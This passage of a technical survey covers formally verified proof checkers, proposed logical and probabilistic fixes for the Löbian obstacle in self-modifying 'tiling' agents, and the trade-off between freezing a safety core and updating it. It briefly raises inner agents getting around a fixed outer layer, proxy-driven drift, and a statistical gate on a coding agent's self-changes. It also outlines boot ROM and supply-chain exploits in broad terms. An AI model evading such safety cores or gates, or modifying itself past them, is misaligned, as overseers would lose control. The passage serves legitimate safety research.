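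Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light with a proof, checked in HOL4, that extends down to its machine code. The proof has two parts. The first shows that Candle accepts only what follows by the rules of higher-order logic, which is a claim about a program, like Milawa's fidelity claim. The second shows that those rules lead only to truths, assuming that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists. HOL4 can't prove this assumption. Most mathematicians would accept it because standard set theory proves it, but it is stronger than anything Candle's own logic supplies.

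Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. CakeML's developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code is correct. No unverified compiler translated the source, so the machine code couldn't have picked up a backdoor like Thompson's from one.

In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a fast calculation function to Candle's kernel, which made some proofs that rely on calculation run several orders of magnitude faster. Milawa's upgrades also added speed, but Candle's developers verified this change by extending the soundness proof in HOL4 rather than by using Candle itself. seL4's maintainers similarly repair their proofs in Isabelle.

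### Coq and Lean

Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean have many more users than Milawa or Candle. In Coq and Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has that type. The kernels that do this are fairly large. According to the MetaCoq project, about one critical bug a year has been found in Coq's kernel, partly because the code relies on unwritten assumptions that later changes can break.

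MetaCoq includes a second checker for most of Coq's language, written and verified in Coq. A 2020 proof shows that it accepts only what Coq's formal rules allow. A fuller version, published in 2025, also proves that it accepts everything those rules allow, for the part of the language it covers. The proofs assume that the rules are strongly normalising, which means that simplifying a well-typed term always ends. Coq can't prove this about its full rules, because that would imply its own consistency. Users of the new checker therefore don't need to trust its code, but they still need to trust the rules. Most users still run the original kernel, which the proofs don't cover.

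Lean4Lean is Mario Carneiro's proof checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the standard kernel. When Carneiro described it in 2024, the proof that it follows Lean's rules was unfinished. He had earlier shown on paper that those rules are consistent if standard set theory is consistent with certain very large infinite sets added, a much stronger assumption than Candle's. Even without a finished proof, a second checker is useful because it can expose a bug that the two programs don't share. Carneiro also plans to use the project to justify future changes to Lean's kernel, which would bring a widely used checker closer to Milawa's approach.

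### What people still have to trust

Without the HOL4 proof, anyone who relies on Milawa has to trust Level 1, its logic and an ordinary Lisp system. The proof replaces much of that with trust in HOL4, whose small kernel runs on an unverified language system. This is probably a good exchange because HOL4 has many other users, but a bug in HOL4 could have let a mistake in the proof through.

The proof also depends on a description of the processor, which Myreen and Davis wrote for the part of the x86 instruction set that Jitawa uses. An earlier 32-bit version had been tested extensively against real chips, but the 64-bit version they used had been tested less. A chip can also have a manufacturing fault. Milawa also relies on the operating system to keep other programs from interfering with its memory, and Davis and Myreen expect the operating system to contain bugs.

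Finally, as with any specification, people have to judge whether the theorem states the property they want proved. The claim that Milawa prints only true formulas depends on a definition of "true" that its developers wrote in HOL4.

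## Proposed ways around the Löbian obstacle

Milawa only has to compare each new checker with the first, but Agent 1, which drives the car, has to show that whatever Agent 2 proves safe really is safe. Since 2013, researchers have looked for ways to reach this conclusion, or something close enough to it.

### Endless sequences of theories

The earlier chain of agents ended at T0 because each theory was weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft looked for a sequence with no end, U1, U2, U3 and so on, where Agent 1 uses U1, Agent 2 uses U2, and each theory proves the next one sound. The simplest attempt takes Un to be Peano arithmetic plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom

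□ₙ₊₁φ → φ

where □ₙ₊₁φ means that Uₙ₊₁ proves φ. This definition is circular, since every theory refers to the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a proof that exactly one sequence fits it.

That sequence is inconsistent. Raising every index in any U1 proof by one gives a proof in U2. U1 can prove this, so it proves □₁φ → □₂φ. Together with its axiom □₂φ → φ, this gives □₁φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem U1 proves everything.

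The draft repairs this by adding a condition to the axiom:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

Here ψ(n) is the statement that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. Agent 1 can check ψ(1) by calculation and then approve Agent 2, which can check ψ(2) and approve Agent 3. But U1 can't prove that ψ holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent, so it can no longer show that raising the indices always works. Every theory in the sequence contains Peano arithmetic, so none is weaker than it.

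The drawback is that U1 proves a false theorem. It can still prove that a contradiction would follow if ψ held for every n, so it also proves that ψ fails for some n and that ZF is therefore inconsistent. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein calls these theories consistent but unsound. She and Paul Christiano constructed a different sequence in which every theory is sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent.

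There is little room to do better. Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein showed that if each theory in an endless sequence proves the next one sound for every sentence, all the theories are unsound. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) discusses a limit that already applies to 2-consistency, a property stronger than consistency but much weaker than full soundness. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves a related limit for theories that also deal with sets of numbers.

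### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows a problem with having every agent fully trust the next. Suppose the car's owner wants its emergency brake tested at least once, with no deadline. Each day's agent can test the brake or leave the job to an identical successor, and it acts only if it can prove that its choice leads to a test.

1. Monday's agent considers leaving the test to Tuesday's agent.
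2. It proves that Tuesday's agent will do only what provably leads to a test.
3. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that a test will happen, and hands over.
4. Tuesday's agent reasons in the same way, and so does every later one.

Every agent has a proof that somebody will test the brake, but nobody ever does, so the agents' logic has proved something false. If the owner sets a deadline of Friday, the paradox disappears because Friday's agent can't pass the job on.

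The paradox depends on a goal that something must *eventually* happen. A consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can't prove a false claim that something never happens, if a finite calculation would reveal any exception. Fallenstein and Christiano's sound sequence might therefore be enough for a core that only has to prevent things, provided its designers can state each goal in this form.

### An unspecified supply of trust

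In parametric polymorphism, the draft's other construction, all the agents use one theory. It contains a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open, and for every φ it has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ⁻)

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose an agent may act once it has proved that the car won't hit anything for κ steps, and that handing over control takes one safe step. Agent 2 acts only on such a proof. From the proof's existence, Agent 1 can conclude only that the car is safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The handover step brings the total to κ, which meets Agent 1's own standard. Agent 2 can approve Agent 3 by the same argument, and no agent has to use a weaker logic than the agent before it.

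The consistency proof starts from κ = 0, where the new axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then whatever the theory proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. So the axioms are true for every whole number κ. An outsider who accepts this can conclude that the car is safe for a million steps, or any other number, though the agents can't prove it themselves.

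The construction also avoids procrastination. If the goal is to test the brake within κ steps, Monday's agent can't prove that leaving it to Tuesday will work, because κ might be 1, so it has to do the test itself. But κ is hard to interpret. The agents in effect plan for a world that lasts an unknown finite time, and nobody has given a convincing reason for a sensible reasoner to think that way. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists a 2014 attempt to extend the idea to transfinite values.

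### Weaver's assertibility

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* replaces truth with the weaker notion of assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, and ■φ means that φ is assertible. Weaver's axioms include φ → ■φ but not ■φ → φ. He also gives up the rule that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With either ■φ → φ or that rule, the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" would produce a contradiction.

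The enlarged theory proves □φ → ■φ about itself, meaning that any sentence it can prove is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule for agents that if φ permits an action, so does ■φ. If an assistant reports that it has proved φ, Agent 1 can act on the report without reading the proof. Under the ordinary rules, it would have to check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

A successor that acts for itself is a harder case. Weaver lets Agent 1 act when it has proved the goal with κ₁ copies of ■ ("it is assertible that") in front of it. Agent 2 needs κ₂ copies, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and each later agent needs one fewer than the agent before it. Trusting Agent 2's proof adds one ■, which makes up the difference, so Agent 1 can approve it. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, but the axioms are still consistent because any single proof mentions only finitely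 many of the κs. Weaver accepts that this solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists.

He proves that if the original theory's axioms are true, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. Still, Agent 1 ends up with a proof that success is assertible, not that it will happen. The designer who wrote the rule for agents has to justify the step from assertible success to actual success.

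### Reflection in a working theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this in HOL4, the prover later used to verify Candle. Given a sentence φ, their program proves "if φ is provable, then φ" under an extra assumption. It uses the assumption to build a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic. Since the rules of the logic are sound, a provable φ must be true in the model. The program then proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside.

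The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by combining sets or by forming the set of all subsets. Standard set theory, if consistent, can't prove that such infinities exist, although many set theorists are comfortable with them. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the logic is verified in a stronger system, the same logic plus the assumption.

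That covers one step down. For a series of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar propose model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals and uses them as a counter, much as parametric polymorphism uses κ. The counter now counts something definite, but the agents' trust in each other rests on a claim about infinite sets that no test of the car could support. The software implements the reflection step, but not a complete agent that keeps replacing itself.

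### Assigning probabilities to one's own statements

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects to agents acting on proof, because any proof about the outside world has to assume probabilities for what the agent observes and for whether its memory is reliable. The proof is therefore no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation. This is a good reason to see whether agents can use probabilities directly instead of proofs.

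In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. They required that if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b". They proved that such a P exists and obeys the ordinary laws of probability.

To see how it copes with self-reference, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5".

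- If P(G) were 0.3, P would be certain that P(G) is below 0.5. That is what G says, so P(G) would have to be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.8, P would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.
- P(G) is therefore exactly 0.5, and P stays uncertain about which side of 0.5 its own value lies on.

A system can be nearly right about its own probabilities without trusting them. Suppose G is the sentence "P(G) < 0.5", where P is the system's probability function. Given that P(G) is below 0.5, G is certain to be true, so the system would treat a low probability for G as a reason to believe it. Fallenstein found in 2014 that a version of the procrastination paradox also recurs in this setting. In addition, no program can compute P.

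### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, gives a method that a computer can run, though far too slowly for practical use. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing list of sentences, as if for a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The method ensures that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Such a trader could profit from any persistent pattern of error it could spot, so these patterns eventually disappear from the prices.

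One consequence is a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ be the prices on day n, Eₙ the expectations they imply, and m a later day. Then

Eₙ[φ × (Pₘ(φ) > p)] ≳ p × Eₙ[Pₘ(φ) > p]

where each statement counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes today that it will later put φ above 90%, it already puts φ at about 90% or more. For instance, it might price "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" at 0.1 today, but on the supposition that its price will one day exceed 0.9, it would value the ticket at about 0.9. The theorem uses a soft threshold, so that a price just above p counts only partly. This stops sentences like G from exploiting a sharp boundary.

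This is much closer to what Agent 1 needs, but the theorem concerns the same program after more thinking, while Agent 2 may be a different program. It also holds in the limit and gives no bound on the errors at the time of the decision. Most importantly, choosing a successor requires estimating what would happen under each option. If the inductor never builds a certain kind of successor, no bet on the result ever pays out, so traders can't correct a bad estimate. The LessWrong index lists a June 2018 post, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", and a preliminary attempt at probabilistic tiling from two months later.

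*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) raises a related possibility, an estimator that revises its numerical estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it raised its estimate of X when it learned that a good argument for a large X exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. But nobody had a clear enough picture of the estimator to test the idea, so it remains a hope.

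### Weaker arithmetic, or a weaker statement of consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories that include enough arithmetic, and Dan Willard found theories just weak enough to avoid it. Ordinary arithmetic proves that any two numbers have a product, and repeated multiplication quickly reaches the huge numbers that Gödel's argument needs to encode statements about statements. Willard's theories don't prove that products always exist, and some of them can consistently include an axiom stating their own consistency.

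Some of Willard's theories can prove a version of every Peano arithmetic theorem that says a checkable property holds for all numbers. The theories in which every two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency only for a restricted style of proof. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard had to weaken the arithmetic further.

A car's core handles speeds and distances that fit in 64 bits, so losing very large products may matter less than it seems. But the car's engineers would have to give up the stronger logic that tools such as Isabelle use. Consistency is also weaker than soundness, which Agent 1 needs for goals such as testing the brake.

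Sergei Artemov, in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), keeps Peano arithmetic but changes what counts as proving it consistent. He replaces Gödel's single sentence about all numbers with a scheme that contains, for each finite proof D, the statement that D doesn't end in a contradiction. He describes a procedure that turns any D into a proof of the corresponding statement, and shows in Peano arithmetic that the procedure always works.

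An argument in Weaver's paper limits what Agent 1 can do with this. Peano arithmetic easily proves that every one of these statements is provable. If D doesn't end in a contradiction, the theory can prove that by checking D's last line. If D does end in a contradiction, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. The same reasoning works for an inconsistent theory, so it is no evidence of consistency. Agent 1 needs one general statement covering proofs that Agent 2 hasn't found yet, and Gödel's theorem blocks the step from "each case is provable" to "all cases are true".

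*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead redesigns the logic of knowledge and belief. It presents two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of how people know and believe things.

### Short proofs and cooperating programs

Real machines can search only for proofs up to some length, but a version of Löb's theorem still applies to such bounded proofs. Andrew Critch proved this version, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it. Let φ(k) be a claim that may depend on the number k. Suppose the theory proves, for all large enough k, that if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, then φ(k) is true. Then for all large enough k, φ(k) has such a proof. The 2026 paper shows that this still holds under a weaker assumption about how compactly a theory can describe its own proofs.

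Limiting the length of Agent 2's proofs does not remove the obstacle. Agent 1 can vouch for all of Agent 2's proofs up to a fixed length by checking every possible one, but that takes longer than doing Agent 2's work.

The bounded theorem is more helpful when the goal is for two programs to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself, and let φ be the statement "both cooperate". If φ is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate. So □φ → φ is provable from the code alone, and by Löb's theorem φ is provable too, so both cooperate. A program that cooperated only with opponents whose source code matched its own would not cooperate with an equivalent program formatted differently.

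*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* applies this to successors. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can ask an oracle what Peano arithmetic proves.

Suppose X accepts Y whenever arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". Then X accepts every Y. By the definition of winning, if X accepts Y, then Y is a winner if X is. So if arithmetic proves that X accepts Y, it also proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner", which makes X accept Y. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves that X accepts Y, whatever Y does.

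The post's better rule is to accept Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step by refusing chocolate, in two by accepting a successor that refuses it, and so on. X always says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If arithmetic proves only truths, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. X accepts itself, since it can't lose faster than itself, and it accepts every program that arithmetic proves to be a winner. Another suggestion was to accept Y only if it provably says yes to chocolate and accepts no successor that X would reject, but under that rule the range of accepted programs can never grow from one program to its successor.

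Like Milawa's claim, the "fewer steps" rule compares a successor with its predecessor and leaves the final judgement to an outsider. It works partly because saying yes to chocolate is trivial to check. The oracle is also uncomputable, though a search for proofs of limited length might replace it.

### Demski's tiling programme

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has moved away from agents that need proof. In a discussion under his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, he said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions were less suspicious. He still expected similar reasoning to matter for cooperation, but hoped to use Payor's lemma there instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma says that if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, it proves φ, and its proof needs no self-referring sentence.

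Demski and colleagues define trust as one agent's preference not to modify another when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a response to every possible situation in a single calculation. It never strictly prefers to modify itself under a fairness assumption, which is that only the agent's outward behaviour affects the results. But we learn almost nothing about trust from this result, because the agent has already made all its future decisions.

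UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can lead it to coordinate its choices badly. Suppose an agent must press a green or red button twice, earning $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and earns $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 has no such reason if several assumptions hold: the agent knows the rule it will use to decide, its choices don't conflict as they do with the buttons, and each self-modification fixes only one other decision. Fixing that decision is then worth no more than leaving it open, because the agent expects to choose the best option anyway. This satisfies the requirement that Agent 1 shouldn't have to predict Agent 2's particular acts.

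One very strong assumption is that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their theorems as sketches and want to rebuild them on logical induction. However, a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its early judgements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on the prices will solve this problem.

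*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note, tries to relax the strong assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. The note argues that a learning agent's average shortfall tends to zero, under further assumptions or if the agent explores enough. Nobody appears to have checked its proofs independently. Even if they are correct, rare large errors can continue while the average tends to zero, and a safety core can't explore by not braking.

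These theorems leave a larger gap, because an agent with no wish to modify itself may still be unable to judge a better design. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, distinguishes trusting one's future self from building a more intelligent successor, and calls the latter harder. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify a modification before adopting it. It also describes a kind of drift that self-trust wouldn't prevent, in which a system's true performance declines because its proxy measure differs from its objective, even though its goals don't change.

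### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Logical strength kept | Kind of guarantee | Open problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endless sequence with a condition | At least Peano arithmetic | Each theory proves the next sound | Every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein and Christiano's sound sequence | At least Peano arithmetic | Each theory proves the next consistent | Doesn't cover goals that something must eventually happen |
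| Parametric polymorphism | The same theory throughout | Safety for κ steps | What κ means to an agent |
| Weaver's assertibility | The same theory throughout | Success is assertible | Getting from assertible to true |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection | Higher-order logic | Whatever is provable is true, given large cardinals | Justifying the cardinals and building a complete agent |
| Probabilistic reflection | Ordinary logic, with probabilities | Nearly exact knowledge of one's own probabilities | Not computable, and doesn't give self-trust |
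| Logical induction | Any theory a program can list | Trust in one's later beliefs, in the limit | Estimating the results of untried actions |
| Willard's theories | Weak arithmetic | Proof of their own consistency | Soundness |
| Artemov's scheme | Peano arithmetic | Each finished proof is free of contradiction | One statement covering proofs not yet found |
| Limits on proof length | The same theory, with short proofs | Case-by-case soundness, at great expense | A bounded Löb theorem still applies |
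| "Can't lose in fewer steps" | Peano arithmetic with an oracle | An outsider can show that every successor is safe | Removing the oracle and handling real goals |
| Demski's UDT 1.0 theorem | Probabilities instead of proofs | No preference for modifying itself | Realistic estimates, and successors smarter than the agent |

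## Freezing the core or letting it grow

A core that never changes has no successor to approve, so its designers can ignore the Löbian obstacle and do without most of the machinery for keys, thresholds and logs. However, they can't fix any mistakes that were in the core when they installed it.

### The case for freezing

Any channel for replacing the core is also a target. The SolarWinds and xz attackers both delivered their code through genuine updates. If the core is in read-only memory, someone who steals a signing key or takes over a maintainer's account still can't change it.

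If the core is frozen, its proof needs no upkeep. The core's developers could put the effort that seL4's team spends on repairing proofs into checking a single version more thoroughly, down to the machine code.

Freezing also lets people rely on a program without trusting its owner. If a smart contract has no proxy that lets the developer swap the code, customers can read the rules before depositing money and know that the developer can't change them later. Similarly, a car maker's promise that its cars always stop for pedestrians would be worth more if the company couldn't withdraw it.

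The rest of the system can still improve, as in Simplex. One participant in an online discussion of tiling agents suggested assuming that an AI's learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level", while everything below it could become very capable. This might make it easier to argue that the AI will have the properties its designers want. Someone replied that if designers don't understand what the algorithm produces, they can't rule out inner agents with their own preferences about self-improvement. This objection is serious because a fixed outer layer is little use if something inside can get around it.

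### A frozen model behind a statistical gate

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps its language model frozen and changes only what surrounds it. The agent can adjust how often it uses each of several short strategy instructions, such as one to make the smallest possible edit. It can also change its harness, which includes the prompts, the tools and the limit on steps. Fixed rules determine which changes are accepted.

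Many agents keep any change that raises their score on a small test. Because the scores are noisy, a useless change may beat the old version nearly half the time, so an agent that tries 200 useless changes could keep almost 100 of them. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers redo their analysis until some version seems to succeed.

*SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, instead limits the chance of *ever* accepting a harmful change, and divides that error budget among all the changes the agent tests. It asks for statistical evidence rather than a logical proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't get in the way. Sengupta's gate for harness changes builds on this method:

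1. The gate runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks with the same random seeds.
2. It calculates a lower bound on the improvement. The bound stays valid however often the agent looks at the results.
3. It subtracts an allowance for the way the change itself alters the situations the agent will meet.
4. It accepts the change if the result is above zero or only slightly below it. Otherwise it keeps the old harness.

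If the total error budget is δ₀, the k-th test may use

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²)

With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 3.1%, the second 0.61% and the tenth 0.026%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. Sengupta points out that the obvious version of this formula, with 2 in place of 3.39, would exceed the budget by about 70% without any visible sign. A designer who had frozen that version into a chip couldn't correct it.

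Sengupta tested the agent on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The added methods included some of the gates, a search for small edits, and tests written by the model itself.

| Frozen model | Bugs fixed without the added methods | Bugs fixed with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 34 |
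| GLM 5.2 | 24 | 28 |

These figures don't test the harness gate, because Sengupta switched it off to save time. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for all the other scheduled methods together. When Sengupta ran the gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no changes. That run still fixed 36 bugs, the most of any run. Sengupta describes it as effectively a repeat of a control run that had fixed 29. Two runs of the same setup therefore differed by seven bugs, while the full set of methods beat the control by only five. Every figure comes from a single run, so luck could explain the gain.

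A smaller gate, for repairs to the harness, produced a more encouraging result. Many of the model's edits had failed to apply, apparently because it was copying text with stray formatting marks. The obvious repair was to strip the marks, but the gate tested this on 34 failed edits and rejected it because it fixed none of them.

Sengupta acknowledges several limits. The statistical methods are sound individually, but nobody has proved that they work together in an agent that generates its own data. The allowance in step 3 depends on a constant that the agent can't measure reliably while it runs. The gate may also keep rejecting changes forever, and it can only select among things the frozen model can already do. GPT-5.5 failed on the same ten bugs in every configuration.

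Replacing Gemma with GPT-5.5 fixed ten more bugs, a bigger gain than the added methods produced for any model, so freezing the model means giving up a lot of improvement. But the model isn't a safety core, since nobody has proved anything about it. The gate is closer to one, and keeping it fixed gives up much less. Even so, a 5% chance of ever accepting a harmful change would be far too high for a car's brakes. The gate also measures average performance, so it could accept a change that helps on most tasks but fails dangerously on a rare one.

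### Flaws that nobody can repair

In September 2019 the researcher axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot code of Apple devices with A5 to A11 chips. It affected hundreds of millions of devices, including iPhones from the 4S to the X and iPads going back to the iPad 2, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019). Apple couldn't repair the boot code because it is in read-only memory. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a security organisation, concluded that replacing the device was the only certain protection.

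The damage was limited, however, because an attacker has to hold the device, connect it to a computer and put it into a recovery mode. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker still can't read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Restarting the device also removes the attacker's changes, partly because the boot code is frozen and the attacker can't write to it either.

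iClarified's *Permanent Unpatchable Bootrom Exploit Released for iPhone 4S to iPhone X!!* reports that axi0mX found the flaw by studying a patch Apple had released in summer 2018. If frozen and updatable code share a flaw, fixing the updatable copy can show attackers where to look in the frozen one.

In June 2026 a group called Paradigm Shift published a similar attack, usbliter8, on the A12 and A13 chips. The Hacker News (2026) lists the iPhone XS, XR and 11, several iPads and Apple Watches, and the HomePod mini among the affected devices. An attacker who has the device and a special circuit board needs less than two seconds. The researchers didn't break into the Secure Enclave, but they warned that control of the boot code might open new ways to attack it. Organisations with sensitive data can replace the affected devices, starting with those in the most sensitive roles, and control who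 can plug anything into them.

Chips from A5 to A13 therefore have permanent, public flaws. The A14 and later chips seem to be safe from usbliter8 because Apple configured their memory protection differently. In effect, Apple updates its boot code only by selling new hardware.

Usbliter8 also shows the limits of proving a core correct once and then freezing it. The underlying fault is in a USB controller designed by another company, Synopsys. A proof about Apple's code would have missed the fault if it assumed the controller worked as described.

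Nvidia had a comparable problem with its Tegra chips. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reported a flaw in their boot code that gives an attacker with USB access full control, including access to secrets stored in the chip's fuses. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) lists the Switch, Google's Pixel C tablet and the Nvidia Shield among the affected devices. Tegra's boot code accepts small patches only until the manufacturer burns a fuse during production, so Nvidia could protect chips that were still in the factory. Temkin had no fix for devices already sold and suggested telling owners about the flaw so they could switch to something else if possible.

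All three attacks start from a USB recovery mode. Manufacturers include this mode so that owners can rescue a device whose other software has failed, but it adds complexity to boot code that nobody can change and exposes that code to anyone who can plug in a cable. Leaving it out would make the boot code simpler and safer, but some broken devices could not be rescued.

### A core that falls behind

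A frozen core can also become inadequate without containing a mistake. Its signature method will become outdated, and the system it guards may gain abilities that the specification doesn't cover. Suppose the car's core checks every steering and braking command, and years later the manufacturer installs a planner that can also send messages to other cars. The planner could cause a crash by sending the car behind a false message that the road is clear. The core wouldn't block the message because its specification covers only this car's movements. A more capable system is likely to find more of these gaps, which is the strongest reason to expect that a core written for today's AI would need changing.

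*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if a system never makes a false claim, and people are entitled to assume this, there are tasks that a person can provably solve and the system can't. The result covers program verification, among other problems. A frozen core that checks programs this way would have to reject some that people can see are safe. An update could let it accept those programs, but the new version would still reject other safe ones. The paper's definitions are strict, and it notes that real systems may use looser ones.

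### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds a serious flaw in a frozen core. A different core gets six updates a year, and each update has a 0.2% chance of being bad. All of these numbers are invented. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is

Frozen core: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Updated core: 1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 11%

The risks are equal when each update has about a 0.85% chance of failure, which gives six updates a combined chance of 5%. Updating therefore looks better if fewer than about one update in 118 is bad.

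This treats every failure as equally serious and ignores how long each one lasts. A flaw in the frozen core remains until someone replaces the hardware, so each car spends an average of 2.2 of the ten years with a known flaw. With the updated core, if every bad update lasts two months, until the next one replaces it, the average is about a week. That leaves out the undiscovered flaws that the updated core presumably has too. If people find these at the same 5% rate and take two months to fix each one, the average rises to between five and six weeks, which is still far less than 2.2 years.

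Counting hacked cars can reverse the result. Suppose there are a million cars, and attackers who have to plug something into each one reach 1,000 a year. The frozen core leads to about 2,200 hacked cars on average. A bad update reaches all million cars at once, so an average of 0.12 bad updates in ten years means an average of 120,000 hacked cars. If the manufacturer sends each update to 1% of cars first and always catches a bad one before sending it to the rest, the average falls to 1,200. But if attackers can exploit the frozen core's flaw by radio, it could affect every car, for an average of 400,000. Whether an attacker needs physical access may matter more than either of the original percentages.

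The calculation also treats failures as accidents, but an attacker can choose when to strike. Someone who finds a flaw in a frozen core can keep it secret for years and use it when it will do the most harm. If the core is updated, an unrelated change might remove the flaw first. But an attacker who targets the update process can wait for an emergency release that reviewers have to rush. A rate of 0.2% based on past accidents would be little help in estimating that risk.

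### Designs in between

The most common compromise is to freeze a very small root and let everything above it change, as in secure boot. If the risk of a flaw is proportional to the amount of code, a root one-tenth the size of the frozen core would have a 0.5% yearly risk and about a 5% risk over ten years. A flaw in the root is still permanent, and the upper layers can still receive bad updates. Apple's experience suggests that the root also tends to be more complex than its designers would like.

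The root can be a set of examples instead of a program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, let an AI agent's evaluation method evolve along with the agent, but tie it to a reference set of ten fixed examples. They audit the result against other examples that the process never reads. This limits how far the evaluation can drift, although ten examples can't cover every way it might go wrong.

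Another option is to accept only updates that tighten the rules. A thief with the signing keys then can't raise the car's speed limit, but the manufacturer can still add a rule about messages to other cars. If the signature method is ageing, the manufacturer could also require a second signature of a newer kind, since requiring both is stricter than requiring one. It would still have to keep the old signature, even if that were inconvenient, because dropping it would loosen the rule.

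But, as with the smart-contract deployer, an excessively strict rule becomes permanent, and a thief can exploit this by setting the limit to zero. A tighter rule can also be dangerous. If an update forbids the car to cross a solid line, the car may be unable to swerve around a child. A frozen minimum, such as "the car may always brake or steer to avoid a collision", would prevent the worst cases, but its designers would have to get it right the first time.

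A waiting period before each change gives people time to notice a bad update and cancel it. Meanwhile, a known flaw stays open, and attackers can find it by studying the pending fix, as axi0mX did with Apple's patch. The delay helps only if someone is looking for problems, and thirty days would have been too short to catch either SolarWinds or xz. If the manufacturer can skip the wait in an emergency, a thief with the right keys can also skip it by declaring an emergency.

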